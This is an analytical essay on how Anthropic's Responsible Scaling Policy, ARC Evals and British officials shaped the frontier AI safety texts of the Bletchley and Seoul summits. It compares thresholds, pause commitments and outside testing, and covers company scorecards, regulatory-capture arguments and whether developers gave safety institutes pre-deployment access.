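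None of the eight procedural commitments in Anthropic's policy required an outside audit. One allowed a "substantial loosening" in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic has rewritten the policy several times since, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has the notes on safety levels in an appendix.

### From the RSP to the summit

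When Anthropic announced its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, it hoped the policy would provide "useful inspiration to policymakers", as well as to nonprofits and other companies. It also hoped that wide adoption would start a "race to the top" on safety. The British government published its own version on 27 October.

According to the UK government, Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, asked companies for their safety policies in September. It is unclear whether she did so before or after Anthropic published the RSP. According to Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries*, the company replied in a letter dated 5 October. The reply covers nine areas that the government had outlined, starting with responsible capability scaling.

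British officials therefore had the category, and probably the name, before Anthropic's letter arrived. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the part of the letter about this area, opens by saying that Anthropic is "heartened" that the government has advocated the idea. So the letter can't have been the source of the category, but the RSP could have been, since officials could have read it in September or perhaps seen it in draft.

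Some ideas may also have passed from governments to companies. Anthropic wrote in the RSP that it had designed its commitments in the spirit of work by the research group ARC Evals and of "emerging government policy proposals" in the UK, EU and US. If the RSP resembles a British paper, that could be partly because Anthropic listened to British officials.

The UK Government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) on 27 October, together with the companies' replies. Officials said the paper was a "potential menu" for a very small number of developers, not government policy, and that they had worked with companies, academics and civil society throughout. It was meant to collect practices that some developers already followed and others that researchers were still considering.

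A paper written in this way was bound to resemble company policies and, on scaling, Anthropic's policy, because no other company had published a scaling policy. The government said in its press release that several companies were "already putting into action" responsible capability scaling, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind had only announced that they were working on policies.

Donelan chaired a discussion of scaling on 1 November, the first day of the summit. It is Roundtable 5 in the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of summaries that officials published that day. Participants disagreed about how far, if at all, developers should scale. They thought companies were making significant progress on safety policies, but wanted the work done "in months, not years". They also called company policies "just the baseline" and wanted governments to set standards and regulate. They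 wanted common tests from trusted outsiders such as the new AI safety institutes.

The summary of Roundtable 5 uses the phrase "responsible, risk-informed, capability scaling policies". It looks like a blend of two companies' names for the same thing, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Risk-Informed Development Policy, which was still unfinished. OpenAI had avoided Anthropic's name because capabilities can jump without a big increase in scale, according to a passage quoted in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), a commentary from MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt work on smarter-than-human AI. Officials may have been trying not to adopt either company's label.

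At the summit, Amodei described the RSP to governments as a set of if-then rules. If a model shows certain dangerous capabilities, the company will not deploy it or train a more powerful one until certain safeguards exist. He expected that at ASL-4 a developer would probably have to make an "affirmative case" that its model was safe, based on a detailed understanding of what was going on inside it.

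Much of the speech was practical advice for other companies. Amodei said he had spent 10 to 20 per cent of his time on the policy for three months, writing several drafts from scratch, and that a co-founder had spent half their time on it. He advised companies to build safety deadlines into their product plans, so that missing one would directly affect their ability to keep training models and ship products on time.

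He hoped governments would turn the best elements of several companies' policies into testing and auditing regimes, though he didn't ask them to write the RSP itself into law. It is hard to imagine better access than a young company's chief executive telling ministers how to build on his own policy. The Seoul text was six months away, so the speech could still affect it.

The UK government wrote in the chair's summary that participants at Bletchley welcomed the paper and the "detailed precedent" it set. Participants also urged all frontier developers to publish and improve such policies, which is close to what the 16 companies promised in Seoul.

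### How the wording changed

Officials divided responsible capability scaling into seven practices:

1. Assess risks before developing and deploying a model, and keep monitoring afterwards.
2. Set risk thresholds in advance.
3. Commit in advance to specific safeguards at each threshold, then assess the remaining risk.
4. Adapt the safeguards to each stage of development and deployment.
5. Prepare to pause if a model reaches a threshold without the agreed safeguards.
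6. Share details of risk assessments and safeguards with governments and other developers.
7. Set up internal accountability and external verification.

The RSP has clear counterparts to the first five items and to the internal half of the seventh, but only a limited one to the sixth. Anthropic planned to share information about vulnerabilities and incidents with other developers, but it mentioned governments mainly in connection with law enforcement, national security and emergencies.

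The table compares the RSP with the British paper and with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, using the text that the UK government published at Seoul.

| | RSP, September 2023 | UK paper, October 2023 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Result by Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Named capabilities, some with a numerical test | Levels of risk, with specific and testable signs | Levels of "intolerable" risk that each company chooses | Kept but softened |
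| Safeguards | Listed for ASL-2 and ASL-3 | Specific safeguards for each threshold, fixed in advance | An account of how the company will choose safeguards | Softened |
| Pausing | Pause training or delay release when safeguards aren't ready | Prepare to pause training or reduce access | Don't develop or deploy if safeguards can't keep risk below the threshold | Kept, with a narrower trigger |
| Accountability | Board approval, named officer, quarterly reports | Possibly board sign-off and named individuals | Assigned roles, responsibilities and resources | Softened |
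| Outside checking | Help from outside experts, but no required audit | Independent evaluators and possibly audits | An explanation of how outsiders are involved, "if at all" | Added by officials, then mostly dropped |

The British paper shares details with the RSP that don't follow from the general idea alone. Officials warned developers about "overshooting" a threshold and suggested lower "buffer" thresholds that would trigger action early. Anthropic had used both words for the same problem and solution. Officials also pointed out that possessing a dangerous model could be risky even if the developer never deployed it, which is the RSP's reason for separating containment from deployment. The British paper's two examples of accountability, board sign-off for the policy and named individuals responsible for key decisions, match arrangements that Anthropic had just announced. Together these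 details make a fairly strong case that the RSP influenced the paper, though they don't show that Anthropic was the original source of the ideas.

A cruder comparison shows an even closer match, but mostly in what the two documents leave out. The *FLI Governance Scorecard Figure* (2023), from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, marked several governance proposals on 12 criteria. The RSP and the British paper got identical marks, passing the same five. Four of those passes were for omissions, such as having no exemption for open-source models or not calling for AI to replace humanity. Deployment guidance from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, got almost the same marks.

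#### Thresholds and safeguards

The British paper defined thresholds differently from the RSP. Anthropic classified a model by its underlying abilities, even if safety training normally kept it from using them, reasoning that a thief could almost certainly undo that training for less than 1 per cent of what the model had cost to train. British officials defined thresholds by the risk a model posed with its existing safeguards. A very capable model with effective safeguards could therefore stay below a British threshold but move up a level under the RSP.

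The Seoul text allows both approaches, letting companies define thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, deployment setting, or other factors. British officials had wanted signs so specific that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached a threshold. In the Seoul text, this became a statement that it "should be possible to assess" whether a threshold had been breached. The RSP defined a catastrophe using numbers for deaths and damage, but the Seoul text refers instead to "severe risks", which it doesn't define.

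The Seoul signatories agreed to take advice on thresholds from "trusted actors", including, where appropriate, their home governments, meaning those of the countries where they are headquartered. Zhipu would consult the Chinese government, for example, and OpenAI the US government. The RSP had no similar provision, and this one probably came from governments, which had an interest in dealing with their own companies.

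The language on safeguards became vaguer at each stage. The RSP has concrete promises for ASL-3, such as keeping records of what users type for at least 30 days so that staff can investigate misuse. British officials wanted specific safeguards for each threshold but let developers choose them. In Seoul, companies promised only to explain how they would identify safeguards and put them in place. A company could keep that promise by describing how it makes decisions, without naming any safeguard it would use at a given threshold.

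#### Pausing

The pause was the part of the RSP that carried over most fully into the Bletchley and Seoul texts. British officials advised developers only to prepare for one, for example by warning customers that they might lose access. The Seoul text was firmer because 16 companies committed in it not to develop or deploy a model at all, "in the extreme", if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds.

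The Seoul text is still weaker than Anthropic's RSP. Anthropic had promised to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind its models, even if it expected the safeguards to be ready within months. The outright ban in the Seoul text applies only when safeguards "cannot be applied", and each company decides whether that condition is met. The signatories also promised to have processes for continuing development only if they judged that the remaining risk would stay below their thresholds. They didn't promise to set aside money for a pause or to test at fixed intervals.

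Participants at Bletchley had discussed much tougher ideas. According to the chair's summary, some suggested that developers should have to prove certain models safe before deploying them, and that governments should test models early in training. Participants in the roundtable on loss of control raised the possibility of an industry-wide pause in some aspects of frontier development. None of these ideas is in the Seoul commitments, which leave each company to set its own thresholds and decide when to stop.

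On the preference attainment measure, Anthropic gained from the Seoul text but did not get all it wanted. The governments settled for a company-run policy of the kind Anthropic had invented or at least popularised, whereas Amodei had asked at Bletchley for governments to go on to build testing and auditing regimes. The text could also have satisfied companies that wanted to avoid binding rules.

#### Accountability and outside checking

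British officials do not seem to have simply copied Anthropic's RSP, because their paper asked for more than the policy offered on risk thresholds that outsiders could verify. Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, compared the two in *Responsible Scaling* (2024). They called the RSP the original example of its kind, but their top recommendations included that Anthropic and other companies define such thresholds.

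The difference is larger on outside evaluation. British officials wanted independent evaluators to have enough time, the ability to fine-tune a model, and access to versions without safety features. They also wanted developers to tell governments when a model reached a threshold, and again before deploying it. These demands would have given the new AI Safety Institute more work, which may be one reason officials made them.

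Very little of this remained in the Seoul text. The signatories said they would consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate" and would explain how, "if at all", outsiders took part in assessing their models. A company that involved no outsiders could comply by saying so. The promise to share sensitive details with home governments is similarly qualified.

The Seoul text's language on outside checking is closer to what developers were already offering than to what British officials had suggested. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of three developers' policies, found that all three set conditions for halting development but only expressed an intention to explore accountability measures such as third-party oversight. The Seoul text similarly combines a firm promise on halting with loose language about outside oversight. Because this fits several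 developers' policies, it gives no particular reason to think that Anthropic wrote the text.

British officials had advised developers to release models on a small or reversible scale first, and to consider the risks of open-sourcing them, because a developer cannot recall a model that anyone can download. The Seoul text also leaves out both recommendations, as well as the term "responsible scaling". The signatories promised to publish a "safety framework", a name that belonged to no particular company.

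### What officials took from other sources

Officials said that six of the nine areas in the British government's paper came from promises that leading companies had made in July 2023: testing models, sharing information, securing model weights, reporting vulnerabilities, identifying AI-generated material, and researching risks. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had signed these pledges, the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, as had Anthropic. Most of the paper therefore can't be explained by the government adopting a policy that Anthropic wrote.

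The RSP itself drew on the same pledges. Anthropic wrote that its safeguards for deploying ASL-2 models overlapped substantially with what it and other companies had pledged to the White House. When those measures appear in a British document, they may well have come directly from the White House pledges rather than through the RSP.

Officials suggested two further areas of their own, monitoring misuse and auditing training data. Reviewers of Anthropic's reply on the second area concluded that the company had apparently misunderstood the question and answered about users' data instead of training data in general. That is an unusually direct clue that Anthropic did not help write that part of the list, since a company that had would be unlikely to misread it.

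Responsible capability scaling is therefore the only one of the nine areas that the RSP is likely to have shaped. At Bletchley this influence was arguably minor, because the British paper listed options and no company had to adopt any of them.

By the Seoul summit, scaling had become the main subject of the text. The first five of the eight numbered commitments cover risk assessment, thresholds, safeguards, what to do when a model reaches a threshold, and improving all of these over time. The other three make companies accountable for the first five and require openness about how they carry them out. The safety framework that companies had to publish before the Paris summit covers the same topics.

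The White House pledges were reduced to a single paragraph near the beginning, where the signatories affirmed existing good practice. That paragraph starts with testing, information sharing and cybersecurity. *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), a summary by the American privacy group EPIC, lists the same three items in the same order.

Anthropic's influence therefore was probably small if we count the areas in the British paper, and large if we look at what governments carried forward to Seoul. The Seoul text is the better guide because companies made promises with a deadline in it. But by then OpenAI had its own framework, and British officials had spent months promoting such frameworks. Some of the promises might have been much the same even if Anthropic had stopped contributing after Bletchley.

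### The Leverhulme scores

In a rapid review from Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues scored how closely six companies' policies matched the British paper. They divided the paper into 42 practices across its nine areas. The group of 15 researchers then compared these practices with the policies the companies had published on 27 October. They gave a company 2 points for each practice it met, 1 if it might have met it and 0 if it failed, so a perfect score was 84. At least two people assigned and checked each score.

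The points in the table are the whole numbers that the published percentages imply.

| Company | Score | Points out of 84 | Where it mainly lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 69 | Data audits |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 63 | Responsible capability scaling |
| Microsoft | 75% | 63 | Responsible capability scaling |
| OpenAI | 74% | 62 | Responsible capability scaling |
| Amazon | 58% | 49 | Reporting and information sharing |
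| Meta | 48% | 40 | Security and misuse monitoring |

Anthropic's first place doesn't show that it influenced the paper, because the scores measure only how closely each company's policy matched the government's list. We would expect Anthropic to score well if officials had based the list on its policy, but also if it had written a thorough reply to a questionnaire whose nine headings it had already seen. The list was also not necessarily a good standard of safety. The reviewers found that all six companies met the practice of doing research to advance AI safety, and suspected that officials had worded it too broadly.

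The ranking doesn't closely match safety branding either. Google DeepMind, a safety-branded developer, tied with Microsoft, which is outside that group, and OpenAI scored one point lower.

Anthropic's lead may come entirely from having published a scaling policy when nobody else had. The seven scaling practices were worth up to 14 points, and Anthropic finished only 6 points ahead of DeepMind and Microsoft. If Anthropic got $a$ points for scaling and DeepMind got $d$, their scores on everything else were $69-a$ and $63-d$. Anthropic stays ahead without the scaling practices only if

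$$a-d<6$$

If Anthropic got all 14 points for scaling, it would have 55 of the other 70. DeepMind or Microsoft would then have outscored it on those 70 if either got fewer than 8 points for scaling, and OpenAI would have if it got fewer than 7.

The reviewers wrote that DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI lost points mainly on scaling. If "mainly" means more than half, DeepMind lost at least 11 of its 21 missing points there and scored no more than 3 for scaling. With scaling excluded, Anthropic would then still lead DeepMind only if it had scored 8 or less for scaling, which is hard to reconcile with the reviewers' remark that it did particularly well there. "Mainly" might only mean that scaling was each company's weakest area, in which case Anthropic could still lead with scaling excluded. Even so, the most natural reading of the review is that Anthropic was ahead because it had a published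 scaling policy, and that its other practices were no better than those of its three closest rivals.

Two people at MIRI ranked the policies by quality rather than by how well they matched the government's list. Nate Soares put Anthropic slightly ahead of OpenAI, mainly because Anthropic seemed to take the possibility of ASL-4 models more seriously. Matthew Gray thought the two were about equal. Both put DeepMind and Microsoft lower, then Amazon, then Meta. Anthropic's high ranking therefore doesn't depend entirely on the British list, though its RSP helped it in these rankings too. Soares would have failed all six companies, and he objected that officials hadn't asked for independent risk assessments.

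Later reviewers used stricter standards and gave much lower scores. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed 12 of the frameworks that developers published after Seoul and found a median score of 18 per cent. A company that adopted all of its peers’ best practices would have scored 54 per cent. The reviewers blamed the low scores on vague commitments that make it hard to predict what a company will do or to tell whether it has done what it promised.

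## Whether the ideas came from the developers or from researchers and officials

The RSP probably shaped the British paper of October 2023, but Anthropic didn't develop the idea of scaling policies alone. If the company only passed on an idea that officials would have heard anyway, the similarity between the two documents reflects little influence on Anthropic's part. The histories of the terms "responsible scaling" and "frontier AI" help to separate Anthropic's contribution from other people's.

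### ARC Evals and the scaling policy

ARC Evals was a non-profit that tested AI models for dangerous abilities. It began inside the Alignment Research Center, which the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano co-founded. In December 2023 it became a separate organisation and changed its name to METR.

When Anthropic announced the RSP, it recognised ARC Evals' leadership in "originating and spearheading" the framework that had inspired its own. Anthropic also named Christiano and thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration" on the first page of the policy. Companies don't often credit others for something they are proud of, so this is good evidence that the idea began with ARC Evals.

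ARC Evals published its own account only on 26 September, a week after Anthropic. In METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the group credited Christiano with much of the intellectual content and described five parts of a good policy:

- Limits: which signs of dangerous capability would make further scaling unsafe.
- Protections: which current safeguards the developer needs to contain catastrophic risks.
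- Evaluation: how it will catch early warnings.
- Response: whether it is ready to pause if capabilities pass the limits before protections improve.
- Accountability: how outsiders can check that it keeps its word.

ARC Evals also suggested an escape clause. A developer could keep scaling if others were creating unacceptable risks and it had tried everything else, provided it admitted that its own scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic has a similar exception for extreme emergencies.

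The British paper covers all five parts, so its general resemblance to the RSP doesn't show which of the two groups officials were following. But Anthropic and the British officials both used the words "overshooting" and "buffers", which don't appear in ARC Evals' post. This favours Anthropic as the source, although ARC Evals published sample language on a separate page that officials could also have used.

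Another phrase also suggests that the UK Government drew on ARC Evals rather than Anthropic. ARC Evals used "autonomous replication and adaptation" for a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new challenges. The UK Government used the same phrase in its October paper as an example of what developers should test for, whereas Anthropic wrote only of "autonomous replication" when it defined ASL-3. British officials also knew the full phrase before the RSP came out, because the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) used it on 7 September to describe ARC Evals' work.

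The Taskforce was the British government team that later became the AI Safety Institute. In the same progress report, it named ARC Evals as one of its first partners and said the two would work closely before the summit to assess risks "just beyond the frontier". Christiano joined the Taskforce's advisory board, alongside the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. ARC Evals was therefore advising the British government before Anthropic published anything about scaling policies.

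The announced partnership was about testing models, but there is a hint that it also extended to scaling policies. ARC Evals wrote that it had been "consulting with several parties" on such policies. In a footnote to those words, it cited a speech and tweets by the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, along with Anthropic's announcement and a California state senator's press release. ARC Evals may have meant that it had advised all of them, or only that all of them had discussed the idea in public.

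ARC Evals and Christiano were not fully independent of the developers. ARC Evals described itself as a partner of Anthropic and OpenAI in evaluating their systems. Christiano was one of the five initial trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Another trustee, Jason Matheny, ran RAND, a research organisation whose staff the Taskforce was also consulting. When Christiano advised the British government, he was both the main originator of the idea and the holder of a formal role at Anthropic, the first company to adopt it. The idea could have reached both the government and Anthropic in much the same form without any lobbying by the company.

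### The term "frontier AI"

The term "frontier AI", which determined which companies mattered at Bletchley, has a different history, in which Anthropic played a smaller part. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues introduced it as their own term in *Frontier AI Regulation* in July 2023. They used it for highly capable foundation models, which people can adapt to many tasks, that could be dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. One example was a model that let a non-expert design and make a new biological weapon.

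Eight of the 24 authors listed an AI developer among their affiliations: four listed OpenAI, two Google DeepMind, one Microsoft and one Cohere For AI, the research lab of the Canadian developer Cohere. A ninth worked on the paper as a contractor for OpenAI. Three of the six lead authors were at OpenAI or DeepMind. The other three were at universities and think tanks, including the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, both British. None of the 24 was from Anthropic, but its co-founder Jack Clark was one of 35 people they thanked for comments. They also noted that authorship didn't imply an employer's endorsement.

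Two months later the British government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. According to UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), ministers said the new name reflected the team's work on systems that could pose "significant risks to public safety and global security". Anderljung and colleagues had used nearly the same phrase, "severe risks to public safety and global security", which suggests that someone in the department had read their paper.

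Some of the same people also did work for the British government. Divya Siddarth, one of the 24 authors, was about to join the Taskforce on secondment from a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project. Sara Hooker of Cohere For AI reviewed a British discussion paper for the summit. Jade Leung, one of the lead authors from OpenAI, joined the government in October 2023 and later became chief technology officer of the AI Safety Institute, according to the institute's *Fourth progress report*. She joined too late to influence the Taskforce's name and had little time to influence the papers published that October.

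Officials changed the definition of "frontier AI" when they adopted the term. The UK Government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023) defines it by how a model compares with the most advanced models of the day, not by how dangerous it is. This definition was easier to apply because nobody had to prove that a model could help to build a weapon. It also made the developers of the most advanced models frontier companies, however safe their products were.

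Anderljung and colleagues had less success with their policy proposals. They wrote that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough, and discussed registration, reporting and possibly licences for deploying or even developing frontier models. The British government adopted their term "frontier" without introducing the licensing they had discussed.

Two months before Anthropic's RSP, a paper with authors from OpenAI and DeepMind proposed that a model's assessed risk should determine whether and how a developer deploys it. Part of the thinking behind scaling policies was therefore already public. Anthropic went further by publishing thresholds and safeguards in advance, and by promising to pause training as well as release.

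### Three accounts of how the ideas reached the summits

There are three plausible explanations for the resemblance between the RSP and the British paper, and each predicts something different:

1. Developers persuaded officials. In that case a company should have had the ideas before officials did, and the official texts should repeat details peculiar to that company.
2. Outside researchers persuaded both. The researchers should then have had the ideas first, the same people should have advised both companies and governments, and some of the researchers' own language should have reached the official texts without passing through a company.
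3. Officials already held these views and chose companies that fitted. If so, the government's agenda should be older than the companies' proposals, and officials should have asked for things that no company was offering.

A piece of evidence $E$ helps to choose between two accounts, $A$ and $B$, only if it is more likely under one than the other. The size of

$$\frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid B)}$$

measures how much it favours $A$. All three accounts predict that the RSP and the British paper would look broadly alike, so for that fact the ratio is close to 1 whichever two we compare. Dates and unusual details are better evidence.

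| Date in 2023 | Event | Account it favours |
|---|---|---|
| July | Researchers and developers' staff publish *Frontier AI Regulation* | Developers or outside researchers |
| 4 September | Britain publishes its objectives for the summit | Officials |
| 7 September | The Taskforce announces its work with ARC Evals and Christiano | Outside researchers |
| 19 September | Anthropic publishes the RSP and credits ARC Evals | Outside researchers |
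| 27 October | Britain publishes its paper, with some wording also found in the RSP | Developers |

#### What officials wanted before the RSP

The UK Government (2023) announced on 4 September that the summit would include talks on how to "operationalise risk-mitigation measures at frontier AI organisations". One of the summit's five objectives was to settle what individual organisations should do to make frontier AI safer. Officials had therefore decided to press companies on safety measures at least 15 days before Anthropic published its policy.

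But those plans did not mention thresholds or pauses, and "measures" could have meant many things. Companies had also had a chance to make their case privately, since Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in May. The agenda was set before the RSP was published, so the published RSP cannot be the reason for it, but earlier conversations with Anthropic could be.

In its reply to the government that October, Anthropic welcomed Britain's support for responsible capability scaling and said it wanted all frontier developers to adopt such policies. The next sentence begins "This motivated the publication of our Responsible Scaling Policy". "This" could refer to the British support, which would mean the government influenced Anthropic, or to Anthropic's wish to see other developers follow, which would not be evidence either way about the government's role. Anthropic also had reason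 to be polite about the government's ideas, because it was answering a minister's letter.

Donelan claimed some of the credit. A week after the summit she told MPs that she had been "advocating for responsible capability scaling", which she called a smoke alarm for AI developers, according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023). She also spoke of a "race to the top", as Anthropic had in September, but politicians use that phrase about many things. Her claim to have promoted the policy is credible, but it doesn't establish whether she or her officials invented it.

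Officials could decide that companies needed safety policies, but they probably needed outside help to work out what should be in them, because their department had only just acquired its experts. The Frontier AI Taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, wrote that in June the whole department had employed one frontier AI researcher. The Taskforce then hired people with experience at DeepMind, Microsoft and several research groups, including Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety.

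#### Who helped with the British papers

Officials named the eight experts who reviewed their discussion paper on capabilities and risks. They included Christiano, Bengio, Hooker, William Isaac of Google DeepMind and Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face. None was an employee of OpenAI or Anthropic. The panel also included the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic about extreme AI risk, so officials didn't consult only people who agreed with them. The UK Government stressed that the reviewers had "only provided comments for consideration".

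That paper describes risks. Officials named no individual contributors to the other paper, which covers what companies should do about those risks. A list of who commented on its scaling chapter would be much better evidence than anything now public.

On the available evidence, the central idea of a scaling policy most likely came from outside researchers, who had it first and were advising both Anthropic and the British government before either published on the subject. Some of the details, such as the buffers and the arrangements for accountability, most likely came from Anthropic's own document. The officials' existing views explain why the summit dealt with company policies at all, and perhaps why officials asked for more outside checking than Anthropic had offered. Those demands may also have come from ARC Evals, an outside evaluator that would have known what access evaluators lacked.

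If Anthropic had never existed, Britain would probably still have asked companies for safety policies, and Christiano and ARC Evals would probably still have recommended something like responsible scaling. Officials would have had no finished company policy to learn from, and the chapter might have been vaguer. This could easily be wrong, particularly if ARC Evals developed the idea through its work with Anthropic.

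### Whether influence required building a model

The seat-at-the-table claim holds only if Anthropic had influence and that influence depended on building frontier models. The origin of scaling policies casts some doubt on the second condition, because ARC Evals had no frontier model of its own. Neither did GovAI, RAND or the Center for AI Safety, whose director, Dan Hendrycks, advised the Taskforce before the summit. The Alignment Research Center, GovAI and the Center for AI Safety were all on the Bletchley guest list.

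ARC Evals learned about dangerous capabilities partly by testing systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, so a defender of the premise could answer that these groups relied on the companies that built models. But this shows only that somebody had to build the models and let outsiders test them. OpenAI would have built GPT-4 whether or not Anthropic existed, and it had also given ARC Evals access. The Taskforce also reported that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had promised the government "deep model access", which let government researchers study frontier systems without building any.

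A better defence is that the idea became more influential when a developer adopted it. A non-profit can describe when a company should pause training, but it has no training run of its own to stop. ARC Evals itself described scaling policies as a step that "safety-concerned labs could take themselves". It expected that once several developers had tested such policies, regulators could draw on their experience and hire the people who had run them. Amodei shared this kind of experience at Bletchley when he advised other companies about deadlines and the time it took to write the policy.

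According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework of this type, 11 others have since adopted similar ones, and the frameworks have become a foundation for regulation. A think tank's blog post probably would not have had the same effect on Anthropic's competitors, because they could have dismissed a proposal as impractical more easily than a policy that a rival was already operating under.

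How much this supports the claim depends on what OpenAI would have done without Anthropic's example. OpenAI was already working on its own policy in October 2023 and adopted it before the Seoul summit. If it would have done so anyway, the Seoul negotiators would still have had a working example, and Anthropic's contribution was mainly to supply one a few months earlier, in time for Bletchley. If OpenAI was responding to Anthropic, Anthropic's contribution was much larger. But OpenAI could have got the idea without Anthropic, because ARC Evals was promoting it to developers in general and OpenAI was one of its partners.

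An organisation therefore didn't need to build a frontier model to supply the idea, but some developer had to adopt it before it could become an industry norm. The premise still holds in a weaker form, in which a safety-focused developer is useful because it will adopt such ideas first. An organisation deciding whether to start developing frontier models would have to weigh that benefit against the possibility that an existing developer would adopt the same ideas a little later anyway.

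### The regulatory-capture criticism

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape rules to serve themselves instead of the public. Critics of the Bletchley summit suspected something similar in its focus on extreme risks. Talk of future catastrophes makes the companies with the most powerful models seem important, draws attention away from harms their products already cause, and can justify rules that smaller competitors can't afford. If a licence and its safety tests cost £10 million a year, for example, they would take 1 per cent of revenue from a company with sales of £1 billion, but half the revenue of one with sales of £20 million.

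*Frontier AI Regulation* gives the criticism some support, since a third of its authors had a developer among their affiliations and it discussed licensing. The paper acknowledged the danger of overregulation, but those developers could probably have got a licence more easily than a start-up under the system it proposed.

The British texts fit the criticism less well. Officials wrote in their October paper that they didn't expect companies doing lower-risk work to consider such a range of measures. A rule that applies only to the leaders does little to protect them from start-ups. In their discussion paper, officials also included a section on societal harms such as bias and disruption to jobs, and listed the concentration of market power among the risk factors. Companies that had captured the process would hardly have wanted market concentration on that list.

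Another version of the criticism is that voluntary policies may let companies look responsible while they avoid binding laws or a halt to development. Readers soon worried that ARC Evals (now METR) was offering scaling policies as a substitute for regulation. On 26 October it edited its post to make clear that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. The edit is good evidence of ARC Evals' intentions, but it doesn't show how companies or ministers would use the policies, and the Seoul commitments were still voluntary.

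Meta is the usual counterexample to the capture theory. It was far richer than Anthropic or OpenAI and could easily have paid for testing and licences, so on the simple version of the theory it should have welcomed a focus on extreme risk, but it opposed one. Its commercial interest was somewhat different, though, because it published its models' weights. Safeguards that depend on controlling access to a model threaten that strategy more than they threaten the business of selling access to a closed model. Meta's opposition is therefore good evidence against the idea that the focus served large AI companies in general, but much weaker evidence against the idea that it served OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

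Bengio and Christiano both took extreme risk seriously, and neither had a closed model to sell. If people like them persuaded the government to focus on that risk, developers may have benefited from a focus they didn't create. Christiano is a less clear example than Bengio because he was an Anthropic trustee, though trustees had no financial stake in the company.

Sunak's later job at Anthropic is weak evidence that the company influenced him in 2023. He became a senior adviser there in October 2025, and critics could see the post as a reward for the attention he gave the company as prime minister. But he took a similar post at the same time at Microsoft, which had no safety brand. Any large AI company would have reason to hire a former prime minister who had started the summit series, whether or not it had influenced him in office. Evidence that he and Anthropic had discussed a job while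 he was still prime minister would be stronger, but no such record is public.

Leung's move is more relevant because it was from OpenAI into government and happened before the summit, so it could have brought a developer's ideas into the civil service.

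## Which companies kept the testing and safety-framework promises

Two summit promises are specific enough to check: letting governments test new models before release, which most accounts trace to Bletchley, and publishing a safety framework before the Paris summit. If a summit text changes only the firms that already agreed with it, the firms that shaped it had little influence over anyone else. OpenAI and Anthropic had safety frameworks before Seoul, so their compliance with the second promise is poor evidence that it changed their behavior. It matters much more whether Meta, Amazon, xAI or Zhipu did something they would not otherwise have done.

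### What companies agreed to at Bletchley

At the end of the summit, Sunak announced that governments and leading AI companies would "work together on testing the safety of new AI models before they are released", according to a 2024 issue of the AI Safety Newsletter. Many people took this as a promise by the companies to hand over their models.

In the statement from Sunak's session, no company promised to give any particular government a model by any particular date, or to delay a release if the tests went badly. According to the UK government's text, developers are responsible for devising and conducting safety testing and for finding technical ways to reduce risks. Governments accepted a growing role in seeing that frontier models "developed within their countries" undergo outside evaluations before and after deployment. They also planned to invest in public testing capacity, work towards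 shared standards, and pass results to other countries where a model would be available. The participants expressed only a "shared ambition" to put all this into practice together.

Read literally, the words about models developed within a country made the US government mainly responsible for testing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and the British government for testing Google DeepMind's. Britain launched its own institute anyway and aimed to have it ready to test the next generation of models. In May 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute described the Bletchley outcome as an agreement "to collaborate on safety evaluations", which is closer to the text than Sunak's announcement was.

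Three companies had made a clearer promise months earlier, in June 2023, when Sunak said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety (The Next Web, *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword*, 2023). It was still unclear what they would share. These are the three safety-branded developers on the broad definition. If they later gave more access than other firms, the summit may not be the reason, because they had already promised access before it.

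### Which companies gave testers access

By February 2024 the British institute had begun testing released models and could also use some unreleased ones, such as Google's Gemini Ultra, according to *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*, a short note on a Financial Times report. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the testers found a risk. No policy prevented a company from releasing a model that the institute considered risky.

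That spring Politico reported that the arrangement had largely failed. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's summary, only Google DeepMind had shared its models with the institute before deployment, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful language model available to the public, without giving the institute any time to test it. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that companies couldn't jump through hoops in every jurisdiction and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

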